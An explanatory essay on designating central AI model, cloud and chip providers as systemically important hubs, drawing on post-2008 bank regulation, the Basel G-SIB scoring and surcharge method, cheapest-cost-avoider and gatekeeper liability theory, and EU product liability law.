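# Designating accountable hubs for systemic AI risk

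## What it means to designate a hub

In regulation, to designate a company, service or product means to name it as part of a class that carries extra duties. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments designated the largest banks and some other financial firms, reasoning that the failure of any one of them could bring down many others. Some lawyers, economists and officials now want to treat the central companies of the AI industry similarly. Such a company is a hub, meaning that many others depend on it or their activity passes through it, so its conduct affects all of them.

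The concern is an event like the following. Several thousand banks, funds and insurers use AI software to help manage their investments. They buy it from hundreds of vendors, but nearly all of it runs on the same three or four AI models. One morning, there is bad news about a large borrower. The programs all respond to the news in much the same way, and within minutes most of the firms are selling the same bonds. The price collapses, firms with no opinion about the borrower have to sell as well, and a pension fund in another country loses a tenth of its value. Each investment firm can defend its reason for selling. The vendors only passed on what the models produced, the models' developers advised nobody in particular, and the cloud companies only rented out computers.

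The episode is invented, but economists who advise the authorities describe the mechanism in similar terms. In a policy note that draws on a December 2025 report for the European Systemic Risk Board, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues imagine AI suggesting similar trading strategies to many different investors, so fast that the process is hard to stop once it goes wrong. A UK parliamentary committee warned in January 2026 that AI trading could amplify "herd behaviour" in a shock, according to FStech's *Treasury Committee demands AI stress tests as finance sector risks crisis*.

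Regulators usually look first to the firm that uses a system. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains that this firm may be unable to manage the risk because its suppliers may keep a known danger confidential or be unaware of it. The danger may also arise only from the combination of several suppliers' work and so stay hidden until the system is in use. Concentration is a further problem. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) points out that a firm can inspect its own software but cannot see how many others rely on the same model, and that its own controls cannot change that number. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes the result as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each company in the chain can plausibly redirect the blame and the injured person goes from one support desk to the next.

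The proposal is to give special duties, in advance, to the few actors at the centre instead of looking for the culprit among thousands of users. The idea predates the present AI industry. Brookings' *The tech industry needs regulation for its systemically important companies* recounts that, after poor security at Twitter caused losses for digital-currency firms, New York's financial regulator called for Twitter and the other large social media companies to be labelled "systemically important". *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) compared AI developers to banks. Financial supervisors are now considering the question. Linklaters' *FCA set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance* records that the same UK committee asked the Treasury to designate major AI and cloud providers before the end of 2026. In the EU, officials indicated in December 2026 that specialist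 AI developers would probably meet their criteria in future, though Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports no such designation yet and no timetable.

### Who is who in the AI supply chain

A general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, can perform many different tasks, and companies can build it into many products. The term comes from EU law. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) notes that people in Britain and the United States more often say "foundation model" or "frontier model". A model becomes an AI system when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface, and it is of little use to a customer until then. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) quotes EU texts that distinguish models from systems in this way.

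A provider is the company that develops a model or system and puts it on the market. An integrator builds a provider's model into its own product, which often makes it the provider of that product. A deployer uses the finished system in its own activity, as a bank does when it screens loan applications. Cloud companies that rent out computing power and firms that design and make chips are further back in the supply chain.

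The deployer may have no contract with the company whose model it relies on. For example, *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) records that IBM rents models from OpenAI when its clients' applications need a larger one. Here OpenAI is the provider, IBM is the integrator and the client is the deployer, and the client may deal only with IBM. Some companies also hold several roles at once. Google, for instance, makes models, runs a cloud business and sells finished products.

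Cen and colleagues tried to identify the hub by measurement. They started from 36 model providers, ran automated searches through news articles, press releases and company blogs from November 2022 to October 2026, and used a language model to extract every relationship the documents described. After filtering, they had a network of 4,520 organisations and about 37,000 links. The top company depended on the measure. Google has the most direct links. NVIDIA, the chip designer, has the most organisations within two steps downstream of it. OpenAI comes first on a measure that gives more weight to links with other well-connected organisations. When the researchers looked only at who supplies whom and ranked companies by how far upstream they sit, TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, came first, followed by several lesser-known suppliers of chips and computing capacity.

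These rankings are based on counts of reported relationships. A small partnership with a press release counts the same as a supply contract worth billions, and private deals are missing. The search also began with the model providers, so it was bound to find the most relationships around them. The figures would therefore be a poor basis for a legal decision. But they do show that "central" has no single meaning, so a legislator has to choose one, and that choice determines which company has the duties.

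### Criterion, decision and duties

A designation needs a criterion for who counts as central, a decision that a particular actor meets it, and duties that follow from that decision. The actor must be able to contest the decision.

*Systemically Important Technology*, a Texas Law Review article that proposes designating technology firms on the banking model, takes its criteria from American financial regulation: size, interconnectedness and substitutability. Size could mean revenue. Interconnectedness concerns how many others are tied to the firm and how much they need it. Substitutability concerns how quickly customers could move elsewhere. If Google Maps went down, most people would open another map. If a cloud company with a third of the market stopped working, the remaining companies might lack the capacity to take its customers. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model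 Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that such criteria already fit a model that many financial firms share, because the criteria concern reliance rather than what the technology can do.

The regulator must also choose what to apply the criterion to. Amazon, for example, is both a retailer and a cloud company. The cloud business probably matters more to other firms, so the regulator has to decide whether to measure all of Amazon or only its cloud business. With AI there are more options, since the duties could apply to a model, the company that made it, the service through which customers reach it, or a finished system.

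The Texas article suggests that regulators start with a simple threshold, such as the number of users or the value of client firms, then request information from the firms above it and invite them to explain why they are or are not dangerous to the rest. The threshold limits how many firms regulators must examine. The hearing matters because a company may exceed any numerical threshold and still be easy to replace, and because the duties cost money. The article would also require regulators to review their designations as markets change. A quicker but cruder method is for legislators to write a number into the law, which leaves little to dispute except the count.

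The duties vary most. A regulator may require a hub to test its products, report serious incidents, submit to outside audits or give supervisors access to its staff and systems. Banks must also hold capital, which is the owners' own money and absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors suffer. Capital requirements are poorly suited to a company whose main danger to others is a defective product or an outage, so writers on AI have looked for equivalents. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* suggests that developers of frontier models should invest in safety research in proportion to the risk and make minimum disclosures. Cecchetti and colleagues consider "skin-in-the-game" requirements, under which AI providers would have a stake in the outcome. They add that these would require very clear legal responsibility when AI contributes to a harm, which the pension fund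 in the example lacks. Designating a hub does not have to relieve anyone else of responsibility. Under the EU's rules for technology suppliers to finance, as Business Quarter notes, banks stay responsible for the risks their suppliers bring.

Instead of designating particular firms, regulators can write rules for an activity and apply them to whoever carries it out. For example, they can require every firm that trades by computer to be able to switch its programs off at once, without having to list the firms. Kress, a scholar of business law, describes how policymakers adopted both approaches for financial firms other than banks after the crisis, then came to treat them as substitutes and largely gave up designation in favour of activity rules. Policymakers have no obvious reason to choose between the two, since activity rules cover small firms that no list would include, and designation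 can cover a supplier that does not carry out the dangerous activity itself.

### Two meanings of systemic risk

Officials usually justify designation by pointing to systemic risk, and they use the phrase for two different things.

In finance, systemic risk is the risk that a whole system breaks down, and not only some of its parts. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) cites this well-known definition by Kaufman and Scott. The trouble spreads through links between institutions. When a bank fails, the banks that lent to it take losses, and some of those fail in turn.

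In EU digital law, "systemic risk" often means harm on a very large scale. The Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess systemic risks, including damage to the health of minors. A video service that keeps millions of teenagers awake poses a systemic risk in this sense even if no other company is affected. The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk by both its reach and its propagation along the value chain. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a US Senate bill, relies on scale alone. It calls a company "systemically important" if it has more than $200 million in yearly receipts from certain lines of AI business, regardless of who depends on it, and would tax the company by taking half of its equity.

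A harm can be large without spreading. The credit bureau Equifax paid at least $575 million to settle claims over a 2017 data breach, but *Systemically Important Technology* observes that the breach did not weaken the security of the other two large American bureaus. Harm can also spread without being large. The same article says that judging firms by their links might leave Google off the list, if its customers could switch easily, and put an obscure supplier of back-office software on it.

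Harm at scale and harm that spreads call for different duties. For harm at scale, the useful duty is to reduce the harm itself, for instance by changing how a platform recommends videos to children. For harm that spreads, a regulator wants buffers, spare suppliers and ways to cut a link before a problem passes along it. Hacker and colleagues complain that a definition based on the capabilities of single models ignores decades of research in finance, which focuses on interaction. They do not object to a threshold as such. It can spare small companies and give everyone a clear rule, so long as lawmakers do not mistake the threshold for the risk.

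### Three sources of harm

Special duties for a hub can help only with harms that the hub can influence. Designations, from banks to AI models, should therefore be judged by how well they address harms from three sources: a fault inside the hub, shared dependence on the hub, and interactions among systems that the hub does not run.

A fault inside the hub is the simplest to deal with. In June 2021 a failure at Fastly, a company that delivers web content for other organisations, took down every site on the British government's gov.uk domain. People could not book COVID-19 tests or file their tax returns. The problem was in one place, and one company was able to fix it. Duties to test, report and keep a backup system ready are meant for failures like this.

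Shared dependence on a hub does damage even when nothing at the hub has broken. Suppose that a model for screening job applications wrongly rejects one suitable candidate in ten. If five employers use five unrelated models with that error rate, the chance that all five reject the same suitable candidate is one in 100,000. If all five use the same model in the same way, it is one in ten. Employers make no more mistakes on average, but the mistakes fall on the same people, who have nowhere else to apply. Better testing by the provider would lower the error rate, but keeping the errors from falling on the same people takes a variety of models, which no single customer has much reason to pay for. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* argues that a shared model also becomes a more rewarding target for attackers as more systems run on it.

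Interaction harm can arise between two booksellers whose pricing programs come from different vendors. One seller has an excellent reputation, so its program charges 25% more than the rival. The rival's program undercuts the first seller by 1%. Both rules make ordinary business sense, but together they multiply the price by almost 1.24 in every round of repricing, and after ten rounds a £20 book costs more than £160. Neither vendor would find anything wrong by testing its own program alone, and there is no company between them to place a duty on.

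Hacker and colleagues sort AI risks differently, by whether they arise in one model, in several, in a model joined to a platform or in a model joined to a public or financial institution. Their category for several models includes both similar models that fail in parallel and agents that act together. Designating hubs requires separating these two cases, because a supplier has some control over how similar its customers' systems are but much less over how those systems interact.

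A sudden sell-off in bonds could come from any of the three sources. A provider might release a faulty update that makes its model misread the news, and a duty to test updates might prevent the crash. Or the model might be sound but give the firms the same advice at the same moment, as in the example at the start. The provider could then warn its customers or the supervisor, if it knew how many customers used the model for trading. Or the firms might use a dozen unrelated models, with each program selling because sales by the others are pushing the price down. In that case, a provider that tested its own model against past prices would see nothing unusual.

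## Why duties might fall on central actors

The model provider in the bond sell-off may have done nothing wrong, so a regulator would need a reason other than fault to give it special duties. One possible reason is that the provider can prevent the harm more cheaply than anyone else. Another is that it can stop its customers from doing harm by refusing to serve them. Legal scholars developed these arguments separately, for different problems, and the arguments support different duties.

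### The cheapest cost avoider

Guido Calabresi, an American law professor, developed the cost argument in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He wanted accident law to reduce the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. He therefore argued that the loss should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest total cost, whether or not it is at fault. That party will pay for a precaution when the precaution costs less than the accidents it prevents, and will otherwise pay for the accidents.

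Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, turned the idea into a test for courts. Under the usual American test for negligence, which comes from the judge Learned Hand, a court works out whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability. Under Hirschoff and Calabresi's test, the court would decide only which party was better placed to make that comparison and act on it, and that party would bear the loss whether or not it was careless.

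A provider that could correct a fault at little cost is still a poor choice to bear the duty if it never hears of the fault. Critics of assigning duties by position also focus on knowledge. Rizzo argues in *The Economics of Strict Liability* that courts cannot reliably identify the cheaper cost avoider when technology is changing and there is no objective measure of social cost. This is a serious difficulty for AI, because models and their uses change within months.

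### Gatekeeper liability

Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986) considers when the law should penalise people who could have prevented a wrong but were not its main perpetrators or beneficiaries. His examples include the accountants and lawyers of a company that commits fraud. An auditor who refuses to approve false accounts can stop the company from using them to sell shares, and gatekeeper liability penalises the auditor who approves them. The term is unrelated to the "gatekeepers" that the EU designates under its Digital Markets Act.

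Kraakman set four conditions for this kind of liability, which Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes in full. In substance they are:

1. The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty on the wrongdoers deters it.
2. The gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to prevent it.
3. The gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and wherever else they could go.
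4. Legal rules can get the gatekeepers to detect it at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the cost to innocent third parties, such as honest clients who must pay for a more suspicious auditor.

The fraudster can prevent a fraud most easily, simply by not committing it. Lawmakers place duties on the auditor because penalties on the fraudster do not work well enough and the company needs the auditor's signature. Calabresi's argument does not require a wrongdoer, so it could justify making a provider correct a model that misreads documents. Gatekeeper liability would apply to a provider whose customer uses the model to write fraudulent emails, but the third condition is hard to meet in that case. If the customer can switch to another model within minutes, refusing service prevents little.

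Gatekeepers differ in how closely they are involved with their clients. In Kraakman's terms, a whistleblower reports wrongdoing, a bouncer turns away customers who fail some simple test, and a chaperone knows its clients well enough to influence what they do. A model provider can easily act as a bouncer by closing accounts, but to act as a chaperone it would have to understand the business of thousands of customers.

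### One provider and 1,000 deployers

Suppose 1,000 pharmacies use one provider's model to read handwritten prescriptions, and the model sometimes misreads the dose. The expected harm to patients is £5,000 a year for each pharmacy, or £5 million altogether. The provider can correct the fault for £400,000 a year. Alternatively, each pharmacy can spend £2,000 a year on a second program that checks doses, for a total of £2 million a year.

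Either precaution is worth taking, but the provider's costs £1.6 million less. If the pharmacies alone are liable, each will spend £2,000 to avoid £5,000 in damages, and together they will spend five times what the correction costs. They could instead pay the provider £400 each to correct the model. Economists since Ronald Coase have pointed out that such bargains can make it matter less whom the law holds liable. Here the bargain might fail because each pharmacy would rather let the others pay, or because none can tell whether the provider has corrected the model.

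The provider's advantage depends on how many pharmacies are exposed to the fault. With 200 pharmacies, the separate programs cost the same as the provider's correction, and with 50 they cost only £100,000. Regulators therefore have a reason to consider the number of dependent firms when designating hubs. But they would have to count the firms that use the model for the dangerous task, and a provider's total number of customers may be a poor guide to that.

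There is also a precaution that only the pharmacies can take. Some patients are allergic to the drug their doctor has prescribed. The prescription does not mention the allergy, so the provider's model cannot detect it, but the pharmacist can ask. The expected harm from not asking is £3,000 a year for each pharmacy, and asking costs £1,000.

| Who is liable | Cost of precautions | Remaining harm | Total |
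|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | £0 | £8 million | £8 million |
| The provider, for everything | £0.4 million | £3 million | £3.4 million |
| The pharmacies, for everything | £3 million | £0 | £3 million |
| The provider for misread doses, the pharmacies for missed allergies | £1.4 million | £0 | £1.4 million |

Putting all liability on the provider is now the worst of the three liability rules, even though the provider can still correct the model far more cheaply than anyone else. Its contracts could require pharmacists to ask about allergies, but it would have trouble finding out whether 1,000 pharmacists were doing so. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states the general principle that where several parties can each reduce a harm, any party the rule exempts from liability will tend to invest too little in reducing it. Splitting the duty also has a drawback, because a court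 must work out which failure injured a particular patient.

### When several systems have to meet

Suppose instead that the pharmacies use AI agents to order medicines. When a drug looks scarce, each agent doubles its usual order, which is a reasonable way to protect that pharmacy's patients. One doubled order makes no difference, but if more than 300 of the 1,000 agents double their orders, the wholesaler runs out and patients elsewhere go without treatment. The expected harm is again £5 million a year. The agents run on models from five providers, each serving 200 pharmacies.

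If one provider spends £400,000 to stop its model from doubling orders, 800 agents will still double theirs and the shortage will occur. A pharmacy that stops on its own also prevents nothing, and its patients may go short. Four of the five providers would have to act to prevent the shortage. Their total cost would be £1.6 million, much less than the harm, but making one provider liable would not get four to act. Even if the law charged each provider a fifth of the damage, a provider would gain from acting only if it expected exactly three others to act.

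No provider or pharmacy can prevent the shortage alone, so the premise that one party's precaution is enough to prevent harm fails. A court therefore cannot rank them by what it would cost each to prevent the shortage. Kraakman's argument does not help either, because his first condition requires misconduct and nobody has misbehaved. Trading and pricing algorithms present the same difficulty in real markets.

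Under Calabresi's argument, the duty may still fall on someone outside the AI supply chain. The wholesaler receives all the orders and could limit each pharmacy to its usual amount, perhaps for £50,000. If all 1,000 pharmacies use the same model, its provider alone can end the shortage for £400,000, and the case for giving it the duty is as strong as it was for misread doses. The cost argument therefore supports duties on a model provider for faults and for shared dependence, but it supports duties for interaction harm only when enough of the systems involved use the provider's model.

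### What happened when intermediaries became gatekeepers

Legislators have already tried gatekeeper duties on internet companies and payment firms. The early American cases concerned defamation. In 1991 a court treated CompuServe, an online service, like a bookseller that had no reason to know what was in a newsletter it carried. In 1995 another court treated its competitor Prodigy like a publisher because Prodigy screened its message boards. Zittrain recounts that the second court recognised its ruling might lead Prodigy to screen less. Congress overrode that decision in 1996 with section 230, which gave online services broad immunity.

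The immunity does not cover copyright. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a company that hosts users' material can protect itself from liability if, among other things, it removes material after a copyright owner complains. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that a host need not comply but loses the protection if it doesn't.

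This arrangement gives hosts a reason to remove too much. In an economic model that The Laboratorium (2023) describes, a host knows only the probability that an item is harmful, and can remove it, leave it up or pay to investigate. Suppose an item has a 10% chance of being unlawful, the damages would be £1,000, and the host earns £5 from it. Leaving it up costs £100 in expected damages, and investigating costs £20, which is also more than the item earns. The host therefore removes an item that is probably lawful, and the person who posted it bears most of the loss.

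Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2021) lists several studies that tested this behaviour directly. In 2004 the Dutch group Bits of Freedom posted a famous nineteenth-century essay through ten internet providers and then sent false copyright complaints. Seven of the ten removed the essay, although it had long been out of copyright. In a smaller Oxford experiment, a British provider removed a text by John Stuart Mill without question, while an American one first required a formal statement under penalty of perjury. The complaint procedure may therefore matter as much as the liability.

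*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) drew on more than 108 million removal requests from a six-month period, most of them about Google's web search. Reviewers checked a random sample by hand and found that nearly 30% of the requests were of questionable validity. In one case in 25, the material was not the work that the sender claimed to own. Bad requests do harm only if the host complies, and Google was acting on 97.5% of requests, according to TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are "Questionable"*.

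Google helped fund the study, although the researchers report that it had no part in the methods or results. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* objects that a sample of notices sent mostly to Google cannot support a claim about all notices. A court might also have upheld some of the requests labelled "questionable". An Israeli study in the Stanford list found far fewer errors. Among requests that actually concerned copyright, at least 88% identified clear infringement and only 5% were probably mistaken. The Stanford list acknowledges that many of its studies come from people with an interest in free expression. Over-blocking certainly happens, but these studies do not show how often it happens overall.

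Many US states prohibited online gambling, but customers could reach foreign websites, so in 2006 Congress required payment firms to have procedures for stopping illegal bets. *What Payment Intermediaries Are Doing About Online Liability and Why It Matters* (MacCarthy, 2010) describes how the card networks did this. Each merchant already had a four-digit code for its type of business, so a bank could refuse any online payment with the gambling code, 7995. Gambling sites had an incentive to pose as other businesses, such as T-shirt shops, so network staff placed test bets by hand and traced them through the payment system.

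MacCarthy, a former Visa executive, judges that the scheme worked. Foreign gambling sites lost access to American customers, and British gambling companies lost an estimated $7.6 billion in market value shortly after the law passed. But the code covered both legal and illegal gambling, so banks could not separate lawful bets from unlawful ones, and the regulations protected them from liability if they blocked both. Even the government's position on horse racing was unclear, since one federal statute appeared to permit online bets that the Department of Justice considered illegal.

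MacCarthy concludes that least cost alone should not decide who gets a duty. Legislators should also consider whether the market is already dealing with the problem, the full costs and benefits, and whether the burden is fair. His former employer had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but he usefully points out that an intermediary may be able to detect a type of activity at the lowest cost and still be bad at deciding whether it is lawful.

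Pressure on payment firms can have similar effects without a new statute. In July 2025, after a campaign urged payment companies to stop serving platforms that sold certain sexually violent games, the games store Itch.io delisted every game marked as adult content (404 Media). A Florida gambling lawsuit tries to hold payment firms responsible more directly by naming five of them as defendants (Lucy, 2026, *Payment processors targeted in Florida gambling lawsuit*).

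### The argument applied to AI developers

Spier and Van Loo (2025) argue that economics no longer justifies a broad shield against liability for online platforms, because platforms can have financial reasons to tolerate bad actors and automated monitoring has made it more feasible to prevent the harm those actors do. In an earlier draft, Spier (2025) adds that many bad actors are "judgment-proof", meaning they cannot pay the damages they owe. This inability to pay fits Kraakman's first condition. Much of the reasoning about platforms also applies to a provider that runs a model on its own computers, because every request passes through the provider's systems.

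*Operational Agency* (2026) instead relies on product liability, the law on harm from defective goods. It focuses on the developer's design choices and notes that manufacturers must already design against reasonably foreseeable misuse. Under this approach, a claimant would not have to show that the developer could have monitored a particular customer.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes nearly the opposite. Developers that joined a system of private oversight would be immune from tort claims (claims for compensation for wrongful harm) when a user's misuse caused the harm. They would remain liable under statutes such as consumer-protection law. A weaker version would give developers a presumption in their favour that a claimant could rebut.

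In copyright law, the US Supreme Court has moved closer to the view of those who oppose gatekeeper liability. A jury had awarded music companies $1 billion against Cox, an internet provider that kept serving customers after repeated reports of illegal downloads. In March 2026 the court rejected liability, holding that a provider must have induced the infringement or tailored its service to it, and that knowing some customers will infringe is not enough. The Congressional Research Service expects the decision to make it harder to hold AI companies liable for their users' infringements too, though Congress could still write a stricter rule.

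The main practical objection is that a provider may not know how people use its model, especially when the deployer deals only with an integrator such as IBM. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) notes that companies that adapt a model may be better able to foresee the risks they add. One reply is to split the duty, as with the pharmacies. The provider would be responsible for faults in the model and for warning its customers about known dangers, while deployers would report failures to the provider. This works reasonably well for faults but less well for misuse. A provider can see that a customer is asking about weaknesses in a computer network, but it often cannot tell whether the customer intends to repair or exploit them. If the provider has to pay for every wrong guess, it has the same reason to refuse lawful customers as the banks had to refuse lawful bets.

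Open weights raise a harder objection. Some developers let anyone download a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. As *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) explains, deployers can then modify the model directly. The developer cannot recall the copies or close an account. Zittrain described a similar loss of control in 2006, after the Supreme Court had ruled against Grokster, which distributed file-sharing software. The ruling had no practical effect on the use of such software because no central service remained to shut down. He expected regulators to turn to software developers and require them to make it possible to recall or alter copies after release.

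Supporters of developer duties can reply that testing before release does not depend on being able to recall a model, and that a company that modifies a model can take responsibility for its changes. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* also suggests that governments encourage the websites that host models to adopt guidance for developers who obtain models through them. Some developers of open models also remain partial hubs. Alibaba, for example, charges customers to run its models on its own cloud service. But in the pharmacy example, a central correction is still not enough if the pharmacies run their own copies. The provider can publish a corrected model for £400,000, but each pharmacy has to install it.

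### What EU law now provides

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that no jurisdiction has deliberately allocated liability across the whole chain of companies behind an AI agent. The EU has allocated some of this liability. The revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), requires member states to have new rules in national law by 9 December 2026. Gibson Dunn's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that these rules extend strict liability, which does not require proof of fault, to stand-alone software, including AI software, and count its developer as a manufacturer.

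The directive comes close to the split duty in the pharmacy example, at least among manufacturers. A company that sells a defective product is liable for it. If the product's manufacturer integrated a defective component, which can be software, and that component made the product defective, the component's maker is liable too. An injured person can claim the full amount from either company, and the companies can then settle their shares. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes liable as a manufacturer. A missing security update can count as a defect, and companies cannot exclude their liability by contract, as Reed Smith notes.

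These rules apply regardless of a company's size or how many others depend on it, so no company has to be designated. They also leave out much of the harm that worries financial regulators. Only natural persons can claim, and only for injury, property damage and certain other losses. Purely financial loss is excluded, so the pension fund in the bond sell-off would get no compensation. Free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt. Courts must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people will use with the one in question, which could help with some interaction harms, but the claimant still has to show that a particular product was defective.

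A deployer that merely uses an AI system carelessly is generally not its manufacturer, so a claim against the deployer depends on national law, which usually requires proof of fault. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to make such claims easier. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* records that the proposal would have let courts order AI providers to produce evidence and, under certain conditions, presume that the fault had caused the damage. In February 2025 the Commission said it expected to drop the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", as Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) reports. It published the formal withdrawal on 6 October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). The EU has therefore made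 it easier to claim against the makers of AI products, while claims against careless deployers still depend on national rules on fault and proof.

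## Global banks: scores, capital surcharges and implicit guarantees

The EU's liability rules cover software makers of any size, but they apply only after someone has been harmed. After the 2008 financial crisis, bank regulators instead listed the banks whose failure would do the most damage and required them to hold extra capital in advance. The list has existed since 2011, so economists have had time to study its effects.

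### Why regulators singled out some banks

In September 2008 the US government allowed the investment bank Lehman Brothers to go bankrupt. A money-market fund that had lent to Lehman could not repay its investors in full. People then withdrew money from similar funds, so those funds cut their lending to financially sound companies. The government rescued the insurer AIG the day after Lehman's bankruptcy, and within three weeks Congress authorised $700 billion to support the financial system.

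The rescues limited the damage but encouraged lenders to expect more of them. A lender who expects the state to save a bank has little reason to charge it more for taking risks. This expectation is called an implicit guarantee because no law promises the rescue, and the extra risk-taking it encourages is called moral hazard. The US Federal Reserve's *Calibrating the GSIB Surcharge* (2015) argued that the largest institutions had too little incentive to guard against their own failure, and that relying on further rescues would also distort competition.

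The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the financial authorities of the major economies, responded to both problems in November 2011. It published a set of policy measures and identified a first group of global systemically important banks, or G-SIBs, as its *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025) recounts. A bank on the list must hold more capital and issue debt that can absorb losses. It must also show that the authorities could wind it down and meet higher supervisory expectations, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Financial Stability Board releases 2025 G-SIB list* (2025).

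### How a bank gets its score

The Basel Committee, a body of central banks and bank supervisors, designed the scoring method. Its *Global systemically important banks* explains that the score should reflect how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely the bank is to fail. A reckless bank and a cautious one with the same volume of business therefore get the same score. Supervisors score the whole banking group, including its foreign subsidiaries, so they don't have to decide which part of a company to designate.

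Five categories count for 20% each:

- Size is the bank's total exposures, roughly everything it has lent, invested or promised.
- Cross-border activity covers what the bank is owed abroad and what it owes there.
- Interconnectedness covers the bank's claims on other financial firms, its debts to them and the securities it has issued.
- Substitutability covers services that customers would struggle to replace: safekeeping of investors' assets, payments, underwriting of new shares and bonds, and trading.
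- Complexity covers privately traded derivatives, assets with no market price and securities that the bank may sell.

For each indicator, supervisors divide the bank's amount by the total for a sample that includes the world's 75 largest banks. They express the share in basis points, so 1% of the total scores 100. They then average the indicators within each category, giving underwriting and trading half the weight of the other two services. The bank's final score is the average of its five category scores.

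Suppose a bank has exposures of €2,246 billion. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)* reports a sample total of €112,282 billion at the end of 2024, so the bank has 2% of the total and scores 200 for size. Its other scores might be as follows.

| Category | The bank's share of the sample's total | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 2% of exposures | 200 |
| Cross-border activity | 4% of foreign claims, 3% of foreign liabilities | 350 |
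| Interconnectedness | 2% of claims on financial firms, 2.5% of debts to them, 3% of securities issued | 250 |
| Substitutability | 10% of assets in safekeeping, 8% of payments, 3% of underwriting, 3% of trading | 700, reduced to 500 |
| Complexity | 4% of derivatives, 2% of assets with no market price, 3% of securities for sale | 300 |
| Average | | 320 |

A bank with a score of at least 130 goes on the list. The Committee sorts listed banks into buckets, each with its own surcharge. The right-hand column below gives the number of banks in each bucket on the newest list, which the FSB published on 25 November 2026 (Yicai Global, *FSB Keeps China’s Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets*, 2026).

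| Bucket | Score | Surcharge | Banks in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | 0 |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | 1 |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | 5 |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | 7 |
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | 16 |

The invented bank falls into bucket 2, so its surcharge is 1.5% of its risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more. If that total is €800 billion, the bank needs an extra €12 billion of common equity, which is mostly money from shareholders and retained profits.

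The cap lowers the invented bank's substitutability score from 700 to 500. Without it, the bank would score 360 overall, move up to bucket 3 and need another €4 billion of capital. The Committee imposed the cap after finding in 2013 that substitutability affected the scores of banks that dominate payments, safekeeping and underwriting more than it had intended. Yet substitutability is the category closest to regulators' concerns about cloud companies and model providers.

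JPMorgan Chase is alone in bucket 4, as it was in 2025. The only banks that changed buckets were BNP Paribas, which moved up to bucket 3, and the Japanese bank MUFG, which moved down to bucket 1. 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026) lists the other banks in bucket 3 as Bank of America, Citigroup, HSBC and the Chinese bank ICBC. The Basel Committee created the top bucket, which is empty, to discourage the largest banks from growing further.

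Supervisors can override the calculated result, but only in exceptional cases and with documented evidence. A bank's home supervisor needs a stronger justification for proposing a lower surcharge than a higher one, while the opposite applies to foreign supervisors. This makes it harder for a government to win favourable treatment for its own bank.

Because the scores are shares of a total, they do not rise when the whole industry becomes riskier. If every bank in the sample doubled its derivatives, no bank's score would change. The scores also do not measure whether banks hold the same assets. Twenty-nine banks with identical bond portfolios could have the same scores as 29 banks with no holdings in common, although the first group would be far more likely to sell together in a panic. Economists have other measures of how much one firm adds to system-wide losses, but the Basel score does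 not include them. The method therefore identifies hubs whose failure would hurt others, but largely misses harm from many firms behaving alike.

### From the score to the surcharge

A score ranks the banks but does not determine how much capital they need. The Federal Reserve calculates that using what it calls the expected impact framework. The expected loss from a bank's failure is the probability that it fails multiplied by the damage to the financial system if it does. The surcharge should reduce the probability until the expected loss is no greater than that of a reference bank, which is a large bank that is not on the list. If a bank's failure would do twice as much damage as the reference bank's, its probability of failure should be half as high.

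The calculation requires an estimate of how capital affects the probability of failure. The Federal Reserve studied the profits and losses of the 50 largest US bank holding companies from 1987 to 2014. Large losses were rarer than small ones, and the pattern implied that extra capital equal to about 1.5% of risk-weighted assets halves the probability of failure. With the further assumption that damage rises in proportion to the score, the surcharge in percentage points is:

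surcharge = 2.18 × ln(bank's score ÷ reference bank's score)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and 2.18 comes from the loss data. With a reference score of 130, the invented bank's ratio is 320 ÷ 130, or 2.46. If the reference bank has a 1 in 200 chance of failing in a given year, the invented bank's chance should be about 1 in 490. The formula gives a surcharge of 1.96%, compared with 1.5% in the Basel bucket. The Federal Reserve chose bands towards the low end of its estimates, and under this method they match the international buckets.

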